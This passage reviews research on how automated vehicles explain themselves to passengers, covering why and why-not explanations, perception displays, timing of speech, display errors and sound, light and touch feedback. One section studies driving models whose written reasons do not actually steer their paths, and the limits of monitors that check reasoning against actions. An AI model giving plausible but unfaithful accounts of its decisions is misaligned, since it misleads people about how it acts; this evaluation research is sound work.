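
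However, they liked "why" explanations best and rated them significantly higher than "why-not" explanations, even though people had learned more from the latter. A designer who relied on passengers' preferences would therefore choose the less instructive of the two.

The contrast may not explain all of the improvement. For near misses and collisions, the why-not explanations emphasized the traffic rule, which could have helped in a quiz about traffic rules. But in scenes with emergency vehicles, both types followed nearly the same template, giving the circumstances and a justification, and the why-not group still did significantly better. The type of explanation mattered most in these scenes and least in ordinary driving, where a passenger can usually work out the reason without help.

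Better understanding did not lead to more trust, although Omeiza had expected it to. Changes in trust did not differ significantly between the groups and had almost no correlation with quiz scores (.037). Trust mostly fell during the experiment, and fewer people wanted to travel in automated vehicles afterwards. Participants had just seen several scenes in which the car failed to avoid a crash, even if another driver was to blame, and a good explanation of a crash is not a reason to trust a car more. As in the earlier simulations, there was no record of the car's reliability to compare their trust with.

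### The case for showing only what the vehicle perceives

Research on real roads casts doubt on whether passengers need reasons. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations in actual vehicles, using mixed reality to add graphics to participants' view of real traffic. They compared graphics of the vehicle's perception, its attention, and both together, shown either all the time or only in risky situations.

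Showing what the vehicle detected improved perceived usability, trust, safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort, although it did not explain the causes of the vehicle's actions. This result deserves more weight than most in this field because it does not come from a simulator. It is also consistent with the online studies described earlier, in which coloured silhouettes of detected objects improved self-rated awareness. Passengers who can see what the vehicle has detected may work out most of the reasons for its actions themselves.

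The result might instead show only that attention graphics explain badly. In this field they are usually heatmaps, which colour the parts of a camera image that most influenced the software's output. Omeiza argues that such maps are often noisy and unlikely to give passengers a clear message. A passenger who sees a warm patch of colour over a pedestrian and part of a shopfront is not told that the car is stopping because the pedestrian is about to cross. A comparison between a perception display and a well-worded sentence could still turn out differently.

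The benefits Kim and colleagues report also differ from what the quiz measured. A passenger may feel safer and better informed when the display shows that the car has detected everyone, yet be no better at predicting whether it will brake. Omeiza's participants, by contrast, learned more from why-not explanations but did not trust the car more. The two results are compatible if showing passengers what the car has detected mainly reassures them, while why-not explanations mainly help them understand its decisions.

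Kim and colleagues also conclude that the estimated probability of danger in traffic could determine when an explanation appears, particularly when passengers have too much information. Passengers would then see no explanations on an empty road. But they may also need an explanation when there is little danger, such as when the car stops for a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement. A display timed by risk alone would stay blank in that case, so it would also have to respond to unusual manoeuvres.

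### When the car should speak

Passengers can hear a spoken explanation without looking at the windshield, but it interrupts whatever they are doing. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, studied when a car should speak despite the interruption. In virtual reality, 41 people aged 19 to 30 sat in the front passenger seat of a fully automated car. They watched the road, did a phone task with natural pauses, or watched a video on the phone.

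Every participant experienced two policies. Under one, a recorded voice announced every event immediately. Under the other, which the researchers call context-sensitive, the voice announced each event immediately, after 20 seconds or not at all. The researchers chose the timing for each event in advance, taking into account its importance and what the passenger was doing.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Context-sensitive policy | Interruption, always at once / context-sensitive | Usefulness, always at once / context-sensitive |
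|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Watching the road | Silence | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silence | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | At once | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | 20 seconds later | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
| Drop-off point blocked | Video | 20 seconds later | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
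| Mild slowdown | Video | Silence | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the context-sensitive policy as much less interrupting overall (2.14 against 3.71) and somewhat more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50). Waiting 20 seconds made a message less interrupting without making it significantly less useful. Silence was also less interrupting, but passengers rated it as less useful than a message in all three cases.

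Both policies played the same recording at the same moment for the emergency vehicle, but their interruption ratings differed by a statistically significant 0.56. Differences of about that size elsewhere in the table may therefore have little to do with the timing of the voice. Most of the differences in interruption ratings are two to four times as large.

The success of the 20-second delay is consistent with Du's finding that explanations work better before an action. The delayed messages were about a later arrival and a blocked drop-off point, which are still useful to know about 20 seconds later, and neither message explained a manoeuvre that was already over. A car that brakes for a hidden child can explain the braking only during or after the event, and this study did not test how long such an explanation can be delayed.

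Average trust was almost identical under the two policies (4.95 and 4.96), but this may hide opposite effects in different events. Trust was lower without a message than with one when a pedestrian crossed (4.63 against 5.29), but higher without one during the mild slowdown (4.98 against 4.29). Neither difference was significant by itself, although the policy's effect on trust varied significantly with the importance of the event.

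Passengers interpreted silence in different ways. One wrote, "I do not need narration for things that are already obvious from the windshield." Another objected that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". People who trusted automated vehicles before the experiment strongly favoured the context-sensitive policy (prior trust had a correlation of .79 with rated appropriateness), while those with less trust wanted to hear that the car had detected the event.

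Hamid and colleagues recommend separating acknowledgement from explanation. The car could briefly confirm that it has noticed something important, and explain later or not at all. For a passenger who is watching the road, a box around a pedestrian might confirm this silently. The virtual car had no such display, so it is still untested whether a box would satisfy the passengers who missed having the voice.

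## Errors, uncertainty and explanations that do not match the vehicle's reasoning

The display was correct in most experiments so far, but on the road it will sometimes be wrong. Passengers can be misled if they misjudge what kind of mistake they are seeing.

A misperception occurs when the software misidentifies or misses something in the street and the display shows the result. For example, the robotaxi that brakes for a plastic bag draws a box labelled "obstacle" around it. The display is working properly, and a passenger who looks up in time can see that the car has mistaken the bag for an obstacle. If the software misses an object altogether, the only sign on the display is a missing box, and some detectors cannot detect whole kinds of object.

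A display error occurs when the software has interpreted the street correctly but the display draws the graphics incorrectly. For example, the box around a pedestrian may lag in a bend and appear a metre to one side of her, or a labelling fault may put a bicycle icon above her head. A misperception would look the same to the passenger. The only clues are that the car still gives way to the pedestrian and, over several rides, that the boxes slip mainly in bends.

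An unfaithful explanation is plausible but does not give the real cause of the action. For example, a robotaxi slows before a crossing, and its display flashes a box around a man waiting at the kerb. The software actually slowed the car because most cars in its training data slow at similar crossings, and it would have done so without him. The passenger can't notice anything wrong on that ride, but someone who passes the crossing every day might notice that the car slows there even when nobody is waiting.

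If the car misperceives something, passengers have reason to trust its driving less, but a display error is only weak evidence about how well it drives. An unfaithful explanation misleads passengers about how the car makes decisions, and in this case they would expect it to slow for the next man it detects at a kerb.

### Specific explanations that expose mistakes

*A Transparency Paradox?* is named for the possibility that details useful to engineers only upset passengers, to whom it hardly matters whether the car has mistaken a van for a bus. In the experiment, 39 people wearing a virtual-reality headset each took three rides of about four to five minutes in a simulated level 4 car that gave spoken explanations.

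On one ride the explanations were vague. The voice called every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle", so it could not reveal a mix-up between a van and a car. On the other two rides the explanations were specific. On one of them, 1 of 22 explanations was wrong, with the voice calling a car a van. The researchers based this error rate on published figures for real classification software. On the third ride, 12 of 24 explanations were wrong. For example, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist, or said the car was moving because the traffic light was switched off, when the light was green.

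| What participants reported | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Times they pressed a button because they felt confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The ride with frequent errors made people significantly more anxious than either of the others. It also felt significantly less safe than the ride with one error, but not significantly less safe than the vague ride. People wanted to take over significantly more on the ride with frequent errors than on the vague ride, but not significantly more than on the ride with one error. The researchers infer from this last result that passengers may tolerate errors without wanting more control. A non-significant difference among 39 people is not enough to support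 that inference, especially as seven of them wrote about wanting to take over after the ride with frequent errors, compared with two after each of the others.

The researchers had expected vague explanations to make people feel safer, but the vague explanations did not. The researchers conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations as long as the car's perception is nearly perfect. However, the ratings for safety and anxiety were practically equal, so a more cautious conclusion is that one small mistake did no measurable harm. The comments somewhat favour detail. Ten participants described the specific explanations on the one-error ride as plausible, compared with two for the vague ones. Six found the vague explanations unintelligible.

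Vague explanations can mislead passengers, which is worse than being unhelpful. They would sound the same in a car that misidentified half of what it detected as in one that was nearly always right, and passengers would probably feel about as safe in both. One participant credited the vehicle with better perception without evidence, writing that with general terms "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings".

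The researchers edited the errors into the speech only, and the simulated car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided every collision. These were technically display errors, but participants were meant to take them for misperceptions by the vehicle, and did. One participant, who had no way to tell during the ride that only the speech was wrong, wrote that the vehicle "did not correctly understand the environment" and that they trusted its judgement less.

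Another participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking that the car was doing the right thing. The eye-tracking data fit this comment. The researchers compared everyone's gaze with that of a colleague who had deliberately watched the lane ahead and the road users mentioned. On average, participants' gaze was closest to the colleague's on the ride with frequent errors (a distance of 3.2, against 7.7 on the one-error ride). The routes differed between rides, which may account for some of this. If errors do make passengers monitor the car, they take away one of the main benefits of a car that needs no supervision.

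### Good driving with a wrong explanation

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) separated the two parts of an explanation, the action and the reason. In an online experiment, 232 people in the United States watched simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each person saw nine drives in three versions, which differed only in the explanation shown on the dashboard and read aloud. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave a wrong reason, replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. The third also gave a wrong action, "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

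| Rating, from 0 to 10 | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All of these differences were significant. When participants had to choose between relying on the car and taking control themselves, about 37 percent chose the car after a correct explanation, 24 percent after an explanation with the wrong reason, and 16 percent after one with both the wrong action and the wrong reason. Stating the wrong action also had a worse effect if that action would have caused a crash. For example, wrongly saying "Turning left" is a worse mistake when there is a lorry on the left than when there is an empty side street.

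The fall in confidence in the car's driving ability surprised the researchers, because the driving was the same in all three versions. This fall resembles the halo effect that Colley and colleagues suspected in their 2022 study. But participants may also have had good reason to lose confidence. Someone who has watched a car drive for 20 seconds knows very little about it. If the car then reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, it may have braked correctly by luck, and it might misjudge a pedestrian's speed next time.

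A wrong explanation is evidence about the car's driving if the explanation and the driving rely on the same perception. If a separate program writes the explanations, the error is evidence mainly about that program. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the car could have separate indicators for the driving and explanation systems, to reassure passengers that it can still drive well when its explanations fail. They add that this could mislead people if the systems are connected.

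The study's design probably contributed to the size of the effect. Participants saw the same drive three times with only the explanation changing, which drew their attention to it. Afterwards they rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability, which the researchers attribute partly to the experiment's emphasis on explanations. Participants' general trust in automated vehicles did not change over the experiment, although each received up to 18 wrong explanations, but they felt they understood less well why such vehicles make their decisions.

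### Whether passengers can check what they see

The participants in both experiments could catch the mistakes because they could see the street. Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with medicine, where it takes an expert to notice that an explanation is wrong. They cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to believe wrong explanations. Passengers can't check the display this way when it shows something they can't see for themselves.

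*Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior* (Woide, Colley and colleagues, 2022) tested this in simulated fog. Twenty-eight licensed drivers sat in a simulated level 4 car that travelled at up to 100 kilometres per hour on a country road with 50 metres of visibility. The car moved out four times to overtake a slower vehicle. Its radar could detect oncoming traffic through the fog, but the participants could not see it. The researchers told them to abort the manoeuvre with the brake pedal whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe, an option that robotaxi passengers do not have.

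Half of the participants had a map on the central screen that showed the road and any oncoming vehicles from above. Within each half, one group met oncoming traffic and the other met none. Participants with both the map and traffic could check the map against the road, because each vehicle it showed came out of the fog when they expected it. At those speeds, they had about a second to see it before it passed. Those with the map but no traffic saw an empty lane on the screen, which could mean that the road was clear or that the radar was useless in fog.

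People who could check the map aborted 18 percent of the overtaking manoeuvres, while the other three groups averaged 68 percent. Oncoming traffic alone cannot explain the lower rate, since people who met traffic without a map also aborted most of the manoeuvres. Participants with a map they could not check reported less trust and a stronger sense of conflict with the car than those with no map. Each group had only seven members, so the 18 percent is about five of 28 manoeuvres, and one or two nervous people could have changed it considerably.

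Woide and colleagues recommend showing the map all the time, so that people can test it in easy conditions before they have to depend on it. The same argument favours a windshield display that marks road users even on clear days. Passengers can check a detection at once and a prediction a few seconds later, but they cannot observe the cause of the car's decision. The passenger at the crossing can confirm that there is a man at the kerb and that the car is slowing, and will then be more convinced by a false explanation of why it slowed.

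### Showing that the software is unsure

A display could warn passengers of possible mistakes by showing how certain the software is. Earlier experiments on such displays had mixed results, according to a summary by Jansen and colleagues. Beller and colleagues found in 2013 that a human-like symbol signalling the system's limits improved trust and situation awareness. In 2018, Kunze and colleagues used colour on an AR windshield display to show uncertainty about steering and acceleration, and the colour conveyed the system's limits effectively. In Helldin's study, however, bars showing reliability lowered trust. Peintner and colleagues found the same in 2022 for bars and percentages, which also slowed people's interactions with the system.

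Jansen and colleagues suggest that Helldin's bars lowered trust because they did not show why the system was uncertain. A half-full bar could mean heavy rain, worn lane markings or a strange object ahead. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, since lower trust is an improvement if the system is unreliable. Most of this work concerned drivers rather than passengers.

Jansen and colleagues instead showed participants the software's unfiltered output. Over three days, 50 people in the United States watched six eight-minute films of a ride through Ulm, one each morning and one each evening, as if commuting in a level 4 or 5 car. The films showed the same kinds of coloured silhouettes and crossing icons as the 2022 study by Colley and colleagues. Real neural networks produced all of them, and the researchers left the mistakes in.

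The software's mistakes were easy to see. Icons flickered as its assessment of a pedestrian changed, and one viewer reported headaches. Others complained that the software had missed several people at a bus stop, mistaken lights for road signs at night, and marked a statue as a person. Even so, trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. Situation awareness and mental workload did not change.

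Flicker is only a rough sign of uncertainty. A network can misclassify a statue yet colour it steadily the whole time it is in view, so the display shows no sign of uncertainty. A person the network misses entirely has no silhouette to flicker. The article is also unclear about whether the icons indicated uncertainty. It lists "prediction unsure" among their meanings in one place, but elsewhere describes the yellow icon as showing a pedestrian who is about to cross.

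### Calibration or habituation

Jansen and colleagues suggest that the recurring mistakes reminded people of the system's limits and helped calibrate their trust. Another possibility is habituation, in which people react less to something simply because they have encountered it many times. Unlike calibration, habituation would raise trust whether or not the car was reliable.

Participants may have been calibrating their trust. They began with only moderate confidence in automated vehicles, rating their ability to detect everything relevant at about 5 out of 10, and then took six rides on which nothing went wrong. Learning that a flickering silhouette doesn't lead to bad driving is useful, provided that the same software is driving. Repetition does not always raise trust. Jansen and colleagues mention a simulator study by Large and colleagues that displayed no uncertainty and found that trust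 stayed level over five days.

But the researchers filmed ordinary journeys and afterwards ran the footage through the networks that drew the silhouettes. Those networks did not control the car, so the smooth rides do not show how a car that relied on them would behave.

The ratings of the vehicle's abilities are more direct evidence against calibration. After each ride, participants rated whether the vehicle recognised all pedestrians perfectly in every situation. Agreement rose after the first morning, although the display kept missing people. If participants had been learning the software's limits, agreement should have fallen. They may have blamed the graphics rather than the car, but several of those who commented treated the graphics as a direct sign of what the car could do.

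Habituation, or growing familiarity in general, therefore fits the results better, but the study had no group without the display, so it can't show whether the graphics contributed to the rise at all. Researchers could help separate the explanations by switching half of the participants, on the third day, to graphics from a network that makes twice as many mistakes. Their trust should fall if they have been calibrating it and hardly change if they have only got used to the flicker.

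### Where an explanation comes from

Whether an explanation can be unfaithful depends on how the software is built. In a modular system, the planner works from a list of detected objects. If the display draws its boxes from the same list, each box shows an object that the planner received. That object may still not have affected the planned path, which engineers can check by deleting it from the list and running the planner again. If the path stays the same, the object wasn't a reason for it.

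An end-to-end network turns camera images into a path without needing a list of objects. To show boxes or sentences on the windshield, engineers have to add another output and train the network to produce them. Let *x* be the images and the car's recent motion, and let *h* = *f*(*x*) be the numbers the network computes from them. One part of the network uses *h* to compute the path, *a* = *g*(*h*), and another uses it to produce the explanation, *c* = *k*(*h*). Because both use *h*, the explanation will often be sensible. But *a* does not depend on *c*, so the car would take the same path with a different explanation or none.

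*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason in words, describes designs of this kind and a practical motive for them: long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Other models write the reason first and then compute the path from both the text and the images. The text can influence the path, but the network can also ignore it and rely on the images.

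Explanations may also fail to match the vehicle's reasoning when engineers add an explanation program to a finished system. *A Transparency Paradox?* used a decision-tree model to predict what a simulated car would do. When the prediction was right, the model generated an explanation from the factors that had most influenced that prediction. If the car stopped, the passenger therefore heard why the model had predicted a stop, which may not have been why the car stopped.

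### Testing whether the written reason steers the car

Researchers can test an explanation by changing it and seeing whether the path changes too. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that take in camera images, write a reason and output a path. They kept the images the same and either edited or deleted the reason. For example, they changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to an instruction to nudge right because of a truck on the left.

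Any change of wording can disturb such a model slightly, so the researchers compared each edit with a paraphrase that kept the meaning:

effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

The path change is the average distance between matching points on the new and original paths. For comparison, the researchers measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the camera images.

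| Model | Text deleted | Different decision written in | Cameras blanked | Path went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

Changing the written decision moved the path only about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras, even in NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, the most responsive of the four models. In ORION, it had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Removing the text affected AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did, which suggests that the model depends more on having some text than on what the text means.

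A weak response to a false sentence is partly desirable, because a well-made system should ignore an inserted instruction to swerve towards a truck that the cameras can plainly see. The test therefore can't rule out that the original text had some influence while it agreed with the images, but it does show that the car doesn't simply decide in words and then carry out the decision.

The last column of the table concerns the unedited text. When AutoVLA's explanation mentioned a move to the left or right, the path usually ended on that side, so its sentences are good "how" explanations even though editing them had little effect on the path. The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because the researchers looked only at where the path ended. A car that nudges left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane by then, or the road may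 have curved to the right. A passenger who noticed a real mismatch would be in the position of Kaufman's participants when the car announced the wrong action, the error that most reduced their confidence in it.

Manalu and colleagues also removed from the camera images an object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, so the text did respond to what was visible, but the path did not always change with the explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a truck on the left as its reason for nudging right. With the truck removed, its new explanation was that it was nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed almost the same. A passenger who checked either explanation against the objects in the street might have found nothing wrong with it.

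In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem with questions about causes. They call an object active if the car's speed, acceleration or direction would have been different had the object been absent for the previous two seconds. A dormant object has no effect now but could have one within half a second, such as a pedestrian beside a crossing who might step out. A distractor is visible but irrelevant, such as a car parked well out of the way. A display that gave faithful reasons would highlight only active objects.

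The researchers asked ten driving models and three general ones 7,285 questions. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, compared with about 46 percent expected from guessing, and four of the 13 did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at adjusting their path when a question changed the scene. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a modest connection between the two abilities, but a fluent answer about causes does not guarantee that the car bases its driving on those causes.

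None of these studies involved passengers, and the experiments that did used explanations that were either right or visibly wrong. Little is known, then, about how people respond to explanations that are plausible but false. *A Transparency Paradox?* cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations, which carry no real information, had positive effects similar to those of genuine ones. If the same holds in a robotaxi, passengers' ratings will not show whether the explanations match the vehicle's reasoning.

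### Checking reasons before showing them

A car could compare its explanation with its planned path and withhold any sentence that doesn't match. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this kind of monitoring while the car is driving. The comparison is difficult because the text refers to the scene, as in "yield to the truck", while the path is a series of coordinates. A monitor would catch an explanation that describes a move to the left when the car goes right, but it could miss a false reason for a correctly described action. For example, if a car slows because it has learned to slow at crossings and the explanation cites a waiting man, the monitor would not catch the error because the sentence and the path agree.

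To catch that, the car would have to work out what it would have done without the man. A modular system can do this by deleting his entry and planning again, but an end-to-end system needs him removed convincingly from every camera image, along with his shadow and reflections. Manalu and colleagues did this with image-editing software and corrected the results by hand, which is too slow for explaining to a passenger why the car has just braked.

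Some newer models don't reason in words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes one that proposes possible driving actions in one-second segments and predicts how the scene would develop after each. By default, it works through two such sequences before choosing a path. A windshield display might draw these proposals as strips on the road. A passenger behind a stopped lorry could then see that the model had evaluated a move into the next lane, which is close to the contrastive explanation that a flashing box cannot give. Engineers would still have to alter the proposals and check whether the final path changed before presenting them as the reasons for it.

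## Sound, speech, light and touch alongside the display

A passenger who is reading, asleep or blind won't see a graphic on the windshield. Morra and colleagues recommend feedback to two or more senses, and their interface adds two sounds to its graphics. An alert warns of danger as the label on the dangerous object starts to flash, and a gentler tone plays when the vehicle detects a new road sign. They tested two versions of the display, both with sound, so the experiment can't show what the sounds contributed.

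### Three reasons for a second channel

Sound can reach passengers who are not looking at the display. A passenger looking at a phone misses the box that the display draws around a cyclist, but may hear a tone and look up. To show that the tone helps passengers understand the car's decisions, researchers would have to give the same windshield display, with and without the tone, to passengers who are busy with something else, then ask them why the car braked. Ratings from people told to watch the road can't show this, because they would have seen the box anyway.

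Repeating a message through a second channel may also make it more reliable. Suppose a passenger misses one graphic in five because of glare and one tone in ten because of noise. If these misses are independent, the passenger misses both one time in fifty. Often they are not independent, since a sleeping passenger misses both. Repetition also does not correct a wrong message. If the car mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle, both channels will present the same mistake, and their agreement may make it more convincing. A test would send one message through each channel alone and through both, and count how often passengers missed or misread it.

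Some passengers cannot see the display at all and need sound or touch instead. Sighted people's preference for or against sound is not relevant to this need. Studies with blind people and people with low vision have to show that they get the information they want.

### What each channel carries well

A tone is quick, and its pitch and rhythm can convey urgency before the listener knows what is wrong, but it conveys a reason only to passengers who have learned what it stands for. A spoken sentence can give the reason, but at 150 words a minute "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 39 metres. The alert in Morra's interface instead makes the passenger look up at a flashing label that shows the reason. The road-sign tone is less useful to someone reading, who would still have to look up to find out which sign it was.

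*Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (Colley, Aescht and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Glatz and colleagues that found speech better suited to time-critical information, and auditory icons, which are sounds that resemble what they stand for, better suited to background information. The usual advice to use tones for urgency and speech for reasons is therefore not settled. Sound can also convey direction. In another 2018 study cited there, Gang and colleagues improved passengers' situation awareness with short tones placed in three-dimensional sound.

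A strip of light can show direction silently at the edge of a passenger's vision. In the 2021 virtual-reality comparison described earlier, a flashing strip helped people judge what the car was about to do, though less than a written sentence did.

Vibration or a slight movement of the seat seems suited to announcing a manoeuvre, because passengers feel it in their bodies, as they will feel the turn or braking that follows. It also disturbs only one passenger, whereas a voice interrupts everyone in the car. However, it is difficult to give these signals a meaning. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier system that used vibration patterns to prepare blind and low-vision passengers for events, but the patterns took considerable effort to memorise.

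### Tones and a screen on a test track

For *Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle "Intentions"*, Basantis (2019) put 37 people in the back of a real car with nobody in the driver's seat. The car followed satellite positions around a closed track at up to 56 kilometres per hour and could not detect anything itself. A researcher posing as another participant sat in the front passenger seat and had a hidden brake.

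Eight people heard tones when the car started, stopped, sped up, slowed down or supposedly detected a hazard in its path. Another eight saw the planned path, pedestrians and roadworks on a screen on the headrest in front of them. Six had both, and fifteen had neither. The researchers had programmed all the tones and pictures in advance.

People who heard the tones reported more comfort (p = .004), trust (p = .002) and safety (p = .0005) than people with the screen, who gave the lowest ratings. Basantis had expected the tones to do worst because they carried the least detail. These p-values are too small because they were calculated as if each person's repeated ratings came from different people. A model that allowed for repeated ratings found significant differences only between driving scenarios. The advantage of the tones is therefore a pattern among small groups that a larger experiment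 would need to confirm.

The screen also showed passengers faults that the tones did not. The car didn't keep exactly to its lane, and the picture sometimes lagged behind the car or put a person in the wrong place. The screen group made eight complaints about inaccurate information and eight about the driving, while the tone group made one about information and none about the driving. Passengers with neither screen nor tones also complained about the driving, often about the noisy steering motor, so the screen can't be the only reason people noticed faults. But if tones raise trust by drawing less attention to a car's drifting, they don't help passengers match their trust to how well the car drives.

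Participants rated the tones significantly better than the screen at communicating the planned path, although no tone represented the path. Basantis suspects that people who liked the tones rated them highly for everything, the same halo effect that appeared in the studies of windshield graphics.

On the last ride, the car drove into an inflatable pedestrian at about 16 kilometres per hour without any warning from the screen or speakers. Only one of the 37 participants pressed the stop button. That person, from the group with tones, said, "I hit the button to try and save him." Usable video existed for 17 people. Five of the six with only a screen showed no reaction before the impact, while all three with only tones reacted in some way. Many people with a screen had been staring at it. Three people are far too few for a conclusion, and some participants thought the button was for emergencies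 inside the car. Still, the video shows how a second display can take a passenger's eyes off the street. A windshield display avoids part of this problem by keeping the passenger's eyes on the road.

Some passengers wanted much simpler cues. On rides with no display or tones, 12 of the 20 comments asking for more information mentioned turn signals, which the car did not use. Ma and colleagues also report that the click of a turn signal reassured blind and low-vision passengers. Most people already know what that sound means, and it comes before the manoeuvre.

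A short briefing also helped. Seven of the people without a display or tones had been told beforehand that the car would not follow the lane markings exactly, that the steering wheel made a noise and that the track was closed to other traffic. They reported significantly more comfort, trust and safety than the eight who had not been told. Knowing that the track was closed may explain much of this difference, but the result suggests that a briefing before departure can matter as much as feedback during the ride.

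### Five channels compared in virtual reality

Schneider compared individual channels in the first of the four experiments in his thesis. Twenty-two people aged 21 to 36 took six rides in a virtual level 5 shuttle, one without feedback and one with each of five kinds of feedback. Every ride included roadworks, an animal on the road and an oncoming car that forced an emergency stop.

Light bars at the front left and right turned green for something the shuttle had detected but did not need to react to, yellow for something it would react to, and red for emergency braking. The sounds were a calming chime, a neutral chime and three warning beeps. A screen showed a miniature model of the surroundings, and text messages named the situation (for example, "construction site"). A motor in a small metal tube under the participant's thighs gave three vibrations to announce a coming situation and six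 faster ones for an immediate reaction.

| Feedback | Overall experience (−3 to 3) | Feeling of control (1–5) | Understood why the shuttle acted (1–5) | Ride was not nerve-racking (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1.09 | 3.55 | 2.64 |
| Light | 1.34 | 2.23 | 3.50 | 2.64 |
| Sound | 0.42 | 1.64 | 3.23 | 2.32 |
| Miniature model | 1.38 | 1.91 | 3.23 | 2.86 |
| Text | 0.22 | 1.41 | 3.68 | 2.45 |
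| Vibration | 0.32 | 1.50 | 2.95 | 1.77 |

Light and the miniature model clearly improved the experience, and only light significantly increased the feeling of control. For sound, the thesis reports a p-value of .024 for overall experience in a table but describes the difference as not significant in the text. A strict correction for comparing five channels would require a p-value below .01, so it is safer to treat the difference as not significant.

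None of the channels significantly improved understanding. Vibration reduced it and made the ride more nerve-racking. The vibration came from a crude buzzing tube under the thighs, and a well-made seat might do better, but the result is consistent with how hard it is to give vibrations a meaning. The light bars made people feel more in control but didn't make the shuttle's actions any clearer to them.

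Schneider's second experiment examined whether transparency improves the experience, the third examined driving speed, and the fourth was the chat-window study of harmless mistakes. He concludes that the first three show the benefits of feedback and the fourth its limits, but the first did not show that feedback improves understanding.

The experiment also leaves the arguments for a second channel largely untested. Participants tried the channels one at a time, so it can't show whether repeating a message in another channel helps. They were told to concentrate on the ride, which removed the main advantage of sound.

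### The same words, heard or read

In 2009, Toffetti and colleagues compared speech with beeps in research on drivers of highly automated cars. A comparison for passengers has to measure understanding and comfort rather than response speed.

*Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis by Avgousti from Delft, compared spoken and text explanations for a level 5 car. In virtual reality, 18 people heard the explanations and another 18 read them at the top of their view. A typical message was "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead." Participants could press one button to make the car more cautious and another to override its decision to stop or drive on.

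Average trust on a seven-point scale was 0.25 points higher with speech than with text, but the difference was not significant (p = .469). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.88, so the data are compatible with a modest advantage for text or a larger one for speech. People who heard the explanations also pressed the buttons about once more on average, whereas people with greater trust would be expected to press them less. That difference was not significant either. If the true difference in trust is as small as the one observed, researchers would need roughly 270 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

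Of 36 participants, 32 found the ride with explanations and buttons the least uncomfortable of three. That ride always came last, after one with neither and one with only buttons, so participants had also had time to get used to the car.

The experiment compared speech with text but did not test the two together. Participants were also watching the road, where they could easily read the text. Speech should have its greatest advantage over text when passengers are looking elsewhere, so the experiment probably underestimates that advantage.

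### Passengers who cannot see the display

Ma and colleagues held six focus groups with 16 blind and low-vision people in Australia, seven of them totally blind. The groups discussed what they needed during a 50-minute ride in a people carrier, with a human driver who did not speak to them. Afterwards they handled objects that stood for different kinds of touch feedback, including a small vibrating motor, a heat pad and modelling clay.

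Most participants preferred voice, which they already used with phones and screen readers, but they did not want it all the time. One said, "We want the information on demand," and another found constant information stressful. Some felt mocked when they were told about a bicycle they could not see. They also saw no point in a seat that vibrated to signal a nearby lorry, because they couldn't do anything about it.

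That objection would rule out most explanations for any passenger, sighted or not, since none of them can steer. But the same participants wanted to know why the car had braked hard, which they couldn't do anything about either. They had probably wanted that explanation because they felt the braking and it worried them, whereas nobody had been wondering about the lorry. A running commentary may raise new questions instead of answering the ones passengers already have about things they've noticed.

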